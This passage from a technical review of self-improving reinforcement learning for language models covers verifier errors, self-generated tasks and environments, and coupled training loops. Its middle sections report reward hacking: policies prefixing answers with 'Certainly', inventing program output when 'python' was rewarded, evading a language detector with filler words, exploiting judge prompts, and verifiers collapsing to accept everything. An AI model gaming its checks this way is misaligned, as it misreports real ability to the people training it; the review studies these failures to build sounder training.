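| RLPR | 0.73 − 0.50 | 0.23 |
| NOVER | 1 / 0.36^(1/3), before an adjustment for the length of the reasoning | 1.41 |

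With an ordinary RLVR checker, the policy would sample an answer, and the checker would return 1 in about 36 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree uses the probability of 0.36 directly in the update. Its estimate is therefore never noisier than the checker's when only one wording of the answer is correct. But the product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the reference answer gets longer. A reference of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. Averages and logarithms work better for long references.

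These rewards are only partly independent of the policy. The reference answer comes from outside the policy, but the policy's own probabilities determine the score. NOVER instead uses a proxy model, which it keeps synchronized with the policy. Yang and colleagues note that RLPR's subtraction does not prove that the reasoning caused the improvement, and that some apparent gains from log-probability rewards may reflect shorter reasoning. A single reference also covers only some of the acceptable answers. An essay that makes a different but equally good argument will make the reference essay less probable and lose reward.

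These methods fit awkwardly at L2. If an expert has to write a reference for every new question, the method remains close to L0, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The case for L2 is much stronger when the reference already exists for some other reason. VR-CLI, for example, trains a model to plan the next chapter of a story. A second, frozen model measures how much the plan lowers the perplexity of the chapter the author actually wrote, so a fall from 20 to 18 is a 10 per cent improvement. Nobody had to write that chapter for the training run, and the policy can't alter the frozen model.

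### Running the program, checking the proof, playing the game

Outcomes in an environment give the most independent evidence of the three kinds. For a program y and a set of tests T, the usual reward is:

R(y) = 1 if y passes every test in T, otherwise 0

Some developers use the fraction of tests passed instead. In RLEF, a method for competitive programming, the policy writes a program, receives the results of some public tests and revises its code. Once the program passes those tests, the reward depends on a private set of tests, so memorizing the public answers is not enough.

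A policy can use a tool even when its reward doesn't come from that tool. ReTool lets a policy run Python while it reasons, but the main reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct. SWE-RL trains on repairs to real software and scores each repair by its similarity to a stored one, so a working repair that differs from the stored one can score badly.

In mathematics, the strictest check is a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its core program, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kimina Prover gives a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The rules of a game can also determine the reward, by deciding who wins. SPIRAL trains one policy by having it play two-player language games against itself. It uses a separate baseline for each role because one side may have an advantage. Since each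 win is also a loss for the same policy, the average result can't show whether its play is improving.

An independent check can still measure the wrong thing. A test suite, for example, covers only the cases its writer thought of. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A function that sorts the list but also deletes duplicates will pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training on code, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

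Lean has a similar weakness one step earlier. A person or model must translate the theorem from ordinary language into Lean, and the kernel does not check that translation. If the translator writes "x is greater than 2" and "x is less than 1" as assumptions, no number satisfies both, so the policy can write a valid but worthless proof of any conclusion. The policy can also miss the reward for a correct proof if the kernel runs out of time.

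### What checking errors do to training

A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right one that it rejects. Let f⁺ and f⁻ be the rates of these errors. A right attempt earns an average reward of 1 − f⁻ and a wrong attempt earns f⁺. Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, what counts is the difference:

J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses this quantity, known as the Youden index (J), to describe how much of the signal remains. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent, J is 0.7, and swapping the two rates gives the same value. If errors occur at random, both kinds are therefore equally harmful by this measure.

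Yang and colleagues nevertheless think false positives do more damage, and they cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). That paper is weak support for the claim. Its original abstract advised developers to put precision first, which means avoiding false positives, but the revised text says that the experiments establish no general preference, partly because swapping the two error rates in the main set-up leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

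Plesner and colleagues show how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python exercises and, with a fixed probability, inverted all the test results for a group of attempts. At rates up to 20 per cent, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without errors, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger.

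Inverting a group's results reverses its advantages, just as the wrong vote for 12 did. But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors on every pass through the data, so a problem that pushed the policy the wrong way once would usually push it the right way next time. A majority vote or a faulty test suite tends to repeat its mistake on the same problem. Training's tolerance of random errors is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate repeated ones.

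The better evidence for an asymmetry comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, who built errors that follow a pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent. Then they planted faults in the checker:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
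| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects every right answer in English | Much slower, but accuracy still improves |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the best result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the best result |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

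A policy can learn to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. With false positives, training leads the policy to exploit the fault. When the checker rewarded any attempt containing "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Once every attempt contained the word, every reward was 1 and learning stopped. When the rewarded word was "python", the policy wrote code that nothing executed, invented an output and gave that as its answer.

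The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues restricted accepted near-misses to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at first, but training ended worse because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low. For the word-based faults, the outcome depended on how often the policy already produced the rewarded pattern and whether attempts with that pattern were better or worse than average. These were artificial faults on a simple task, and real checkers may combine several. False negatives can also be permanent. If a checker rejects every answer in some field, the policy learns nothing from training on that field.

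Using a perfect checker on one step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work.

Outside an experiment, nobody has a perfect checker. The training record can't replace one, because it shows a 1 both for a correct attempt and for a wrong attempt that the checker accepted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the observations available during training are not, in general, enough to detect these accepted errors. They add audits, which separately check whether attempts are correct, and use the results to correct the update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. In their experiments, which included a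 language model, auditing only some of the attempts was enough to achieve both.

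## Tasks and environments generated during training: L3

An L2 method changes how training scores the exercises but keeps the same exercises. When Zuo and colleagues replaced the answer key with a majority vote, for example, the model still practised on the same benchmark questions. In the expression for expected reward, R changed, while the task distribution Π and the environment ℰ stayed as people had set them.

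Yang and colleagues see a benefit in keeping the training exercises fixed. If scores rise, a developer can credit the reward or the update rule, because the exercises did not change. But a fixed set of exercises cannot reveal a weakness in a subject it leaves out, however many attempts the policy makes.

At L3, the training system generates, discovers, selects or reorganizes tasks and environments while the policy learns. People set the broad goals, constraints and starting conditions. Some systems write new tasks for an environment that people built, such as puzzles for a Python interpreter. Others also build the environment, such as a simulated online shop with a database of orders. Building the environment is harder because a shop that fails to record purchases spoils every task set in it, while a bad puzzle wastes only one exercise.

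### Absolute Zero: the interpreter writes the answer key

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model both to write programming exercises (as the *proposer*) and to solve them (as the *solver*). Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might sort a list and return the second number, so the input [5, 2, 9] gives the output 5. The solver may have to predict the output (deduction), find an input that produces 5 (abduction), or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs (induction).

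The loop runs as follows:

1. Before any training, the base model fills a store with exercises. It starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.
2. The proposer reads several stored exercises and writes a new program and input, under an instruction to make them different from what it has read. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a short description.
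3. Python runs the program. The software rejects the exercise if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package on a forbidden list, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output completes the exercise, which joins the store.
4. The solver attempts the exercise and Python checks the answer. For abduction, any input that produces the right output counts. For induction, the solver sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the other half.
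5. The solver's success rate determines the proposer's reward, and a joint update trains the model in both roles. The baseline is an average for each combination of role and exercise type, six in all, where GRPO would use an average for each problem.

Because Python computes the answer, the proposer can write an exercise that it could not solve itself. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses a similar idea for long tasks in software. It stores a reference for the final state that a task should produce, and sometimes for intermediate states. The solver sees only the task description and can earn partial reward by reaching the intermediate states.

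Zhao, Wu and their co-workers tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, AMC and MATH-500. The training exercises contained no problems from these benchmarks. The table gives average scores before and after training, and the overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
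| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The paper's headline comparison is between its 7B Coder model, which scored 50.4, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned from 57,000 curated problems and scored 48.6, but the two started from different base models. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that base, about the same as the 46.7 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On Llama, too, a method with curated problems did slightly better than Absolute Zero, scoring 20.5. Absolute Zero was clearly ahead among models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, scoring 50.4 against 44.3 for the best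 rival trained on curated coding problems. These results show that exercises a model writes for itself can compete with a human collection, but not that they are generally better.

The "zero" in the name refers to the training exercises. People still supplied the interpreter, the three exercise types, the prompts, the forbidden list, and the text and code the base models had learned from. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and call for safety research on this kind of training.

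### How hard should a new task be?

If developers rewarded a proposer whenever the solver failed, it would learn to write impossible tasks. Rewarding it for the solver's successes would produce trivial ones. Yang and colleagues describe the usual compromise as a *learnability* score:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The score is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward. The square root of that variance, the standard deviation, sets the strength of a GRPO update, so a high-scoring task would move the policy a lot.

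Yang and colleagues attribute a score of this form to Absolute Zero, but the Absolute Zero paper defines a different one, in which the proposer gets 0 if the solver always or never succeeds and 1 − p otherwise, where p is the solver's success rate.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third formula because it has no interpreter to supply answers. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. It first trains the Challenger against a frozen Solver, then trains the Solver on a filtered set of the Challenger's questions, with majority-vote answers as labels, and repeats. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the Challenger's reward as 1 − 2|m − ½|, where m is the probability of the Solver's most common answer. In practice, m has to be estimated from a sample of attempts.

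With eight attempts at each task, the three formulas give:

| Attempts that succeed (for R-Zero, that give the most common answer) | Learnability | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns use different scales, so only their shapes are comparable. Learnability and R-Zero's reward both peak at one half. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for a task that the solver gets right only once.

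In practice it favours hard tasks less strongly than the table suggests, because the solver often fails every attempt at a very hard task, which then earns nothing. If a task's true success rate is p, the average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. With sixteen attempts the peak falls to about p = 0.17, so giving the solver more attempts also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

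None of the three formulas measures whether practice on a task would help. For example, a program could scramble a long input and return a digit from 0 to 7. It would pass the test for consistent output, and a solver that can't follow the scrambling would still guess right about one time in eight. The proposer could then receive a reward of 0.875 for a task that teaches nothing. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly objects that R-Zero's formula measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a question would teach the solver to use its tools.

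Another weakness of R-Zero's reward is that it measures agreement between the Solver's attempts rather than correctness. If four attempts answer 12 and four answer 15, the Challenger gets the full reward even if the right answer is 17. A vote is also least reliable on questions that split the Solver. VentureBeat reports that 79 per cent of the voted labels were right in the first iteration and that the share fell as the questions got harder. *Video-Zero* (2026), a similar method for questions about videos, keeps a question only if between 30 and 80 per cent of attempts agree. The lower limit removes questions with unreliable labels, and the upper limit removes easy questions.

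Even with these labels, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also report general reasoning gains of 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 points for OctoThinker-3B after three iterations. Apart from the base models, people mainly contributed the prompts, the filter and the reward formula.

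A system can also adjust tasks that are too easy or too hard, as *SETA* (2026) does for tasks in a command-line terminal. If the policy solves a task more than half the time, a model adds constraints or steps. If the policy never solves it, the model removes some of them. For tasks in between, the model changes the subject or the set of tools but keeps the difficulty roughly the same. Every altered task goes through the same validation as a new one, since changing the difficulty can easily break a test.

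### The same exercise in new clothes

A proposer can generate tasks of the right difficulty and still teach very little. Once it finds a template that earns a good reward, such as arithmetic with remainders, it can keep reusing that template with different numbers. *Curriculum collapse* is the narrowing of self-generated tasks to repetitive, trivial or impossible ones. Difficulty scores address trivial and impossible tasks, but repetition needs a separate remedy. Absolute Zero addresses it mainly by instructing the proposer to write something different from the stored examples.

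*SPICE* (2025) bases its problems on a large collection of documents. One model alternates between two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a problem based on it. As the Reasoner, it has to solve the problem without seeing the document. If the document describes a bridge, for instance, the Challenger might ask for a quantity that can be calculated from the bridge's measurements.

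Using documents addresses two weaknesses of generating questions from memory. The first is that the model may hallucinate a fact and then train on it, whereas a document gives the answer some outside support. The second is that the proposer and solver have the same knowledge, so the proposer has trouble generating questions beyond it. Reading a document gives the Challenger an information advantage over the solver. *SPICE* reports better results than self-play without documents in mathematics and general reasoning.

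People wrote the documents, but not for this training run, so they still provide little. The quality of the answers depends on the documents and on how accurately the Challenger reads them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same approach to search agents, replacing the fixed collection with a search environment. Its proposer writes questions that take different numbers of search steps to answer, and no one supplies training questions or answers.

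Filters can also help. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to call software tools, removes duplicate tasks and keeps those on which a frozen solver gives consistent answers. Removing duplicates catches copies and close variants but does not introduce subjects that are new to the proposer, which an outside source can do.

### From drawing mazes to writing software

Research on automatic environment design began before the work on language models. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method with three learners. An adversary designs an environment, such as a maze, and two agents called the protagonist and the antagonist both try to solve it. The adversary's reward is the *regret*:

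regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

If a maze has no exit, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0. An empty room also gives a regret of 0, because both agents score 1. If the antagonist solves a maze 90 per cent of the time and the protagonist 20 per cent, the regret is 0.7. The adversary therefore looks for environments that are hard for the protagonist but that the antagonist can solve. As the protagonist masters the simple ones, the adversary has to make more complex ones to earn the same reward.

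In the paper's experiments, PAIRED agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on random environments or against an adversary rewarded only for their failure, and they did better in unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the adversary produces the environments in which the protagonist falls furthest short of the best possible policy.

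Regret also handles the scrambled-digit exercise better than learnability does. Two agents that can only guess have the same average score, so the exercise has zero regret on average. However, this method requires training a second agent, and it will miss any weakness that both agents share.

PAIRED's adversary fills in the layout of a simulator that people programmed, but language models can write the program itself. *Agent World Model* (2026) builds each environment from a database, an interface and verification code. In a hotel-booking environment, for example, the database would hold the reservations. The interface would define which tools the agent can call, what it sees in response and how each call changes the database. The verification code would then check whether the agent had cancelled the right booking.

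The alternative is to have a language model simulate the hotel's responses. This is flexible, but the responses may not reflect a cancellation made two steps earlier, and the reward then depends on the simulator's version of the booking. A database would keep a record of the cancellation. According to Yang and colleagues, *Agent World Model* starts from compact schemas, generates the parts in stages and automatically corrects invalid ones. This removes much of the manual programming, though code that runs can still implement the wrong rule.

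### Checks before an environment enters training

The simplest check runs a *reference solution*, a worked answer that the builder supplies with the task. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) admits a generated environment only if its reference solution earns full reward under the generated tests. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) also requires that a solution that does nothing fail.

*LegoEnv* (2026) has the most exact version, with five conditions. Suppose an agent must refund order 17 in a shop. The verifier has positive assertions about what must change and negative assertions about what must stay the same, such as the record of order 18.

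| Condition | Fault it rules out |
|---|---|
| At the start, every positive assertion is false and every negative one is true | Order 17 already has its refund |
| After the reference solution, every assertion is true | No sequence of actions could pass |
| For each positive assertion, removing some step of the reference solution makes it false | An assertion passes whether or not the agent makes the refund |
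| For each negative assertion, some possible state makes it false | An assertion about order 18 could never fail |
| A reset restores the starting state | One attempt's refund remains for the next |

These conditions make failure informative, because a passing reference solution shows that the environment is at least solvable even when every attempt by the policy fails. However, the same builder writes the request, the verifier and the reference solution. If it confuses the two orders, so that the reference solution refunds order 18 and the verifier expects that refund, all five conditions can hold even though an agent that does what the request asks will get no reward.

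EvoEnv, described in *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), adds a check on meaning. It trains one policy to write small Python environments and to solve problems drawn from them. Each environment's code generates any number of problems, states each one in words, computes a reference answer and scores the policy's response. For instance, a sorting environment draws random numbers and sorts them with Python's own function, and the policy must sort the same numbers without running code.

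The method relies on tasks that are easier to program or check than to solve in words. In a subset-sum problem, for example, the solver must find numbers in a list that add up to a target. With the list 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and the target 21, one answer is 8 and 13. Finding an answer in a long list can be hard. But a program can create a solvable problem by choosing the numbers first and using their sum as the target, and it can check an answer by adding.

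A candidate environment has to pass four stages:

- *Mechanical checks* test whether the code runs, gives the same problem from the same random seed, and produces different problems from different seeds. The scorer has to accept the reference answer and reject altered or malformed ones.
- *Review of meaning* looks for code that computes something other than what the problem asks. The policy reviews the code and examples three times, and one rejection is enough to exclude the environment.
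- *Difficulty* depends on eight sample problems with one attempt at each. The policy has to solve at least one of the eight and fail at least one.
- *Novelty* compares the environment's code and wording with those of earlier environments, using a separate frozen model. Comparing both catches old code with a new story as well as an old problem in new code.

The reward for writing environments depends on the mechanical checks, difficulty and novelty, but not on the reviews. If the reviews counted, training could teach the policy to tailor its code to the reviewer, a danger that Zhou's self-judging experiment demonstrated. The difficulty reward peaks at a success rate of 30 per cent, below the 50 per cent that learnability favours, because Shi and colleagues expect environments solved half the time to become too easy soon. Novelty gets more weight when recent environments resemble each other.

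Eight attempts give a rough estimate of difficulty. An environment with a true success rate of 5 per cent fails the test about two-thirds of the time, and one with a rate of 30 per cent fails about 6 per cent of the time. The estimate also combines results from different problems. If the policy always solves the short lists and never the long ones, an environment could score 50 per cent, but the attempts at any single problem would all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO no signal.

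Shi and colleagues tested the method on three model families. Their strongest evidence comes from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already good at reasoning. EvoEnv raised its average benchmark score from 72.4 to 74.8, while training on either a fixed set of public problems or a fixed set of hand-written environments lowered it. The gain is modest, but it supports the case for practice material that changes as the model does. People provided ten starting environments, the required code structure, a list of permitted Python libraries and the admission rules.

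Writing the verifier as frozen code stops the reward from drifting as the policy changes, but it does not correct mistakes already in the code. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy cannot game such a verifier, but the faulty checkers that Egashira and colleagues built were also fixed programs, and one of them caused training to collapse.

Running agents in an environment can expose faults that a code review misses. *AutoEnv* (2025) first removes generated environments that crash, hang, or cannot reliably produce valid levels. It then runs two agents built on different language models in the rest to check that the rewards reflect skill rather than chance.

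People may still have to find the faults that nobody thought to test for. During development of the system in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, reviewers inspected environments that had passed every automatic check and turned each problem they found into a new criterion, until they found no more. Most of that work comes before the main run, so it need not count as continued human provision. But the criteria may no longer be adequate if the generator later produces unfamiliar kinds of environments. Yang and colleagues warn that checking generated simulators can bring back much of the human work that the method was supposed to save.

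### ZeroGUI: new tasks in borrowed applications

*ZeroGUI* (2025) trains agents to operate ordinary software through its graphical interface, by clicking and typing. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposes tasks based on the current screen, such as sorting a spreadsheet column by date. After the agent attempts a task, a vision-language model judges from screenshots whether it succeeded, without seeing the agent's own claim of success. The attempt earns a reward only if repeated judgments agree. After training on these tasks, the agent can adapt further on the test tasks, with the same kind of reward.

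The method improved an agent based on Aguvis-7B by 63 per cent and one based on UI-TARS-7B-DPO by 14 per cent. These gains are relative, so a rise from 10 to 16.3 per cent of tasks completed would count as a 63 per cent improvement.

ZeroGUI needs no new human-written tasks or success checks, so its task supply fits L3. But people built the applications, and the model that judges success existed before the run. Yang and colleagues treat ZeroGUI as a boundary case because it generates neither its environment nor its verifier. They say the same of proposer-and-solver loops that depend on a fixed Python interpreter, so Absolute Zero is also a boundary case. Their definition of L3 mentions generated tasks, curricula and environments, while their fuller discussion requires a continuing supply of tasks and settings in which to carry them out. Live applications can provide those settings, so ZeroGUI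 meets the second description if discovered environments count as well as constructed ones.

Borrowed applications have an advantage over synthetic ones because they behave exactly as real software does. The reward is their weak point, because a screenshot may not show whether the program saved the file, and the judge's errors affect every attempt it scores.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* presents VeriEnv, a system that uses language models to copy real websites as executable programs. Because the training software can inspect the copy's internal state, a program can check the tasks that an agent generates, without a model judging screenshots. Agents trained this way also did well on websites they had not practised on. The reward is more reliable than ZeroGUI's, but the agent also learns any differences between the copy and the real site.

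## Reward, tasks and policy changing together: L4

An L3 system keeps changing what the policy practises on, but other parts of the loop usually stay fixed. ZeroGUI's judge existed before the run, and Absolute Zero uses the same Python interpreter throughout. At L4, the scoring, tasks, environments and policy all adapt, and a change in one leads to changes in the others. Yang and colleagues require this loop to persist without anyone maintaining its curriculum or evaluator. People still set the goals and limits and audit the results independently.

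Suppose a company trains a model to write server software in this way. After a while the policy passes nearly every task, but its programs still fail when many users change the same record at once. The task generator then produces more tasks of that kind. These tasks need a simulated server with many simultaneous users, so the system builds one. The old tests often miss these bugs, so the system has to improve the evaluator too. The policy then trains on the new tasks, and the next round starts from its remaining mistakes. If an engineer had to spot the weakness or repair the tests each time, the run would fall short of L4.

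L4 therefore requires more than the absence of people. A judge built and frozen before the run needs no further human work, but a method that uses one does not qualify because the judge does not adapt. Taken literally, this rule is too strict, since every programming run depends on an interpreter, and nobody would want that to change with the policy. A more workable test is whether the fixed part limits what the policy can learn. An interpreter can run programs far harder than the policy can currently write, whereas a fixed judge may fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones once the tasks are hard enough.

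### What adapts in the nearest systems

Yang and colleagues discuss several systems that couple some of these parts:

| System | What changes during training | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Programs and the unit tests that check them | The software that runs both |
| Self-Challenging agents | Tasks, each with its own checking code | The tools the agent uses |
| SPIRAL | The opponent, and so the matches | The rules of the games |
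| POET (2019) | A population of environments and the agents in them | The reward |
| Agent-World (2026) | Environments, and tasks aimed at the policy's weaknesses | Not specified |

In CURE, programs expose weaknesses in the generated tests, and better tests give more informative feedback on the next programs. For example, a function might be required to return the largest number in a list. If the only test uses the list 3, 7, 5, a program that always returns the second number will pass. Adding a test with the list 9, 2, 4 exposes the error. But running a program against a test only checks whether the two agree, so a wrong program can pass if the test has the same mistake, such as using the number furthest from zero instead of the largest.

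Self-Challenging agents practise using software tools. Each generated task includes an instruction, a function that checks the outcome, a reference solution and some failure cases. If the task is to move a meeting, a failure case might move the wrong one, and the checking function should reject it. The tasks and their checks change together, but the tools, such as the calendar, stay the same.

SPIRAL's policy plays against improving copies of itself, so its matches get harder without anyone arranging them. This also makes training less stable, because a move that beat an earlier copy may lose to a later one. Using a separate baseline for each role reduces this noise. The policy can become very good at the games it is given, but the method does not create new ones.

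POET, which predates this work on language models, develops populations of environments and agents together, using a reward that people specify. It also transfers solutions between environments, since what an agent learned in one may help in another.

Agent-World comes closest to the server example. It builds environments from databases and executable tools, trains the policy across many of them, identifies the policy's weaknesses, generates tasks to target them, and starts another round. Yang and colleagues conclude that no current system closes the entire loop, because fixed software, game rules, task sources or evaluation objectives still provide outside structure. They name CURE, Self-Challenging agents, SPIRAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. Their conclusion is less firmly supported for Agent-World, the strongest candidate, because they do not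 name it. The main doubt about Agent-World is whether its evaluation improves along with its tasks.

Two systems published in September 2026 also change their tasks as the policy improves. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents on real mobile devices. Tasks leave the active pool once the policy completes them reliably, and the pool gradually fills with harder ones. This adapts the experience, but is little evidence of whether the scoring also adapts.

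*CoEvo* (2026), a method for multi-step causal reasoning, deliberately keeps its scoring fixed. One model both proposes and solves scenarios, while a deterministic program based on codified domain knowledge checks each scenario and fixes its hidden answer before training. If the solver's attempts conflict and the program cannot resolve the conflict, the method gives no reward and later creates a new scenario designed to bring out the missing evidence. Because the method has no trained judge, the policy cannot increase its reward by influencing a judge to make the same mistakes. The method is limited to subjects for which somebody has codified the knowledge.

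### A claim to a complete loop

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, claimed to have built a complete self-improvement loop without external validation. Qwen2.5-7B generated practice integration problems, solved them and judged its own solutions. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43 per cent, compared with 42 for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead over GPT-4o is less than the value of one problem and means little.

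Only the policy changed during this loop. The judge was a frozen copy of the original Qwen2.5-7B, and the practice problems were 9,000 generated variants of the exam's questions. Simonds and colleagues think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau, and they suggest updating it together with the policy. Their loop therefore doesn't fully meet the definition of L4, and the fixed judge is the most important gap.

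People also did a good deal of work on the judge. In separate experiments with Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, the team tried four judging prompts and used a formal checker to measure how well the judge performed with each. All four worked early in training, but the policy later learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training went about as well as with the formal checker, and accuracy rose by roughly 20 per cent. No outside check gave rewards in that run, but the team used the formal checker to find out which prompt the policy did not exploit.

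On a simpler set of integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10 per cent of bad solutions and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of good ones. J, the measure used for L2 checkers, was 0.8, which leaves most of the training signal intact, and the policy improved. But the rate of false acceptances rose gradually during training, so a measurement taken at the start would have overstated the judge's accuracy.

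A policy can improve under a judge that is worse at the task. When GPT-4o judged a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the model's score rose from 50 to 67 per cent, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42. Checking an integral can be easier than finding one, because the checker can differentiate the answer. The team stopped the run because of cost while the score was still rising, so the result does not show how long a fixed judge like this would remain adequate.

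### A verifier that learns to accept everything

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains the judge too instead of freezing it. It uses questions about long documents, and one model takes three roles. As the *questioner*, the model writes a question and a reference answer from some of the documents. As the *responder*, it answers with all the documents available. As the *verifier*, it judges whether the response means the same as the reference answer. All three roles contribute to the same update.

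The verifier judges each response eight separate times, and the majority verdict decides. Each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. If the majority wrongly accepts a response, training therefore reinforces that error, as it does at L2 when the majority vote over answers is mistaken.

Yang and colleagues, who review the method, report that when the verifier learns only from these majority verdicts, its errors accumulate until it labels every response as correct. The responder earns 1 if either the verifier or a simple matching rule accepts its answer, so the rule cannot overturn a false acceptance. Every response then earns 1, which leaves the responder no differences in reward to learn from. The questioner earns the most when the responder succeeds half the time and nothing when it always succeeds, so every valid question now earns 0. The verifier's verdicts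 are unanimous, so they provide no training signal either. The verifier's errors have therefore stopped useful learning in all three roles, even though the responder's average reward is at its maximum.

*SPELL* prevents this with a matching rule that accepts a response if it contains the reference answer. The verifier trains on cases where its majority vote agrees with the rule, plus a limited sample of cases where they conflict. Keeping some conflicts makes sense because the rule is crude. If the reference is "12", it rejects a correct response that spells out "twelve" and accepts one that says "more than 12". The documents are the only evidence from outside the model. The same model also writes the reference answer, so the rule will accept a response that repeats the questioner's mistake.

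With this protection, the method worked well across 12 models. On six benchmarks of long-document questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 26.7 to 40.6. Ordinary training on a fixed set of questions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 40.8. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a much stronger starting model, *SPELL* added 2.0 points while the fixed set added nothing. This supports using tasks that adapt, at least when the policy is too strong to improve on the available ones.

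### Answering improves faster than checking

A coupled loop might also be safe if a policy that got better at solving tasks automatically got better at checking them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this with three Qwen2.5 models and *DAPO*'s mathematics problems. They trained one version of each model to answer the problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. Then they asked every version to judge solutions written by a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements:

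| Model | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to answer did not improve checking in the two smaller models, and the 3B model got worse at it. The 7B model's checking improved by 4.4 points from learning to answer, almost as much as from learning to check. This model therefore fits Chen and colleagues' description of a persistent gap between the two abilities less well than the smaller models do. Three models from one family cannot show whether the gap closes with size.

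Training models only to check answers also made them better at answering. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 38.4 per cent after training to check and 38.9 per cent after training to answer, and the model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average to 40.3 per cent. This gives developers of a coupled loop a good reason to train checking explicitly.

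The verifier still needs something to train on. In these experiments, a rule compared each attempt with *DAPO*'s stored answer, and the policy earned its reward by predicting the rule's verdict. A system that invents its own tasks has no such answers unless an environment can supply them. If it uses majority verdicts instead, it risks the collapse that *SPELL* had to prevent. A small stream of tasks with checkable outcomes could train the verifier, but what it learns might not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

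### Plateaus below training with true labels

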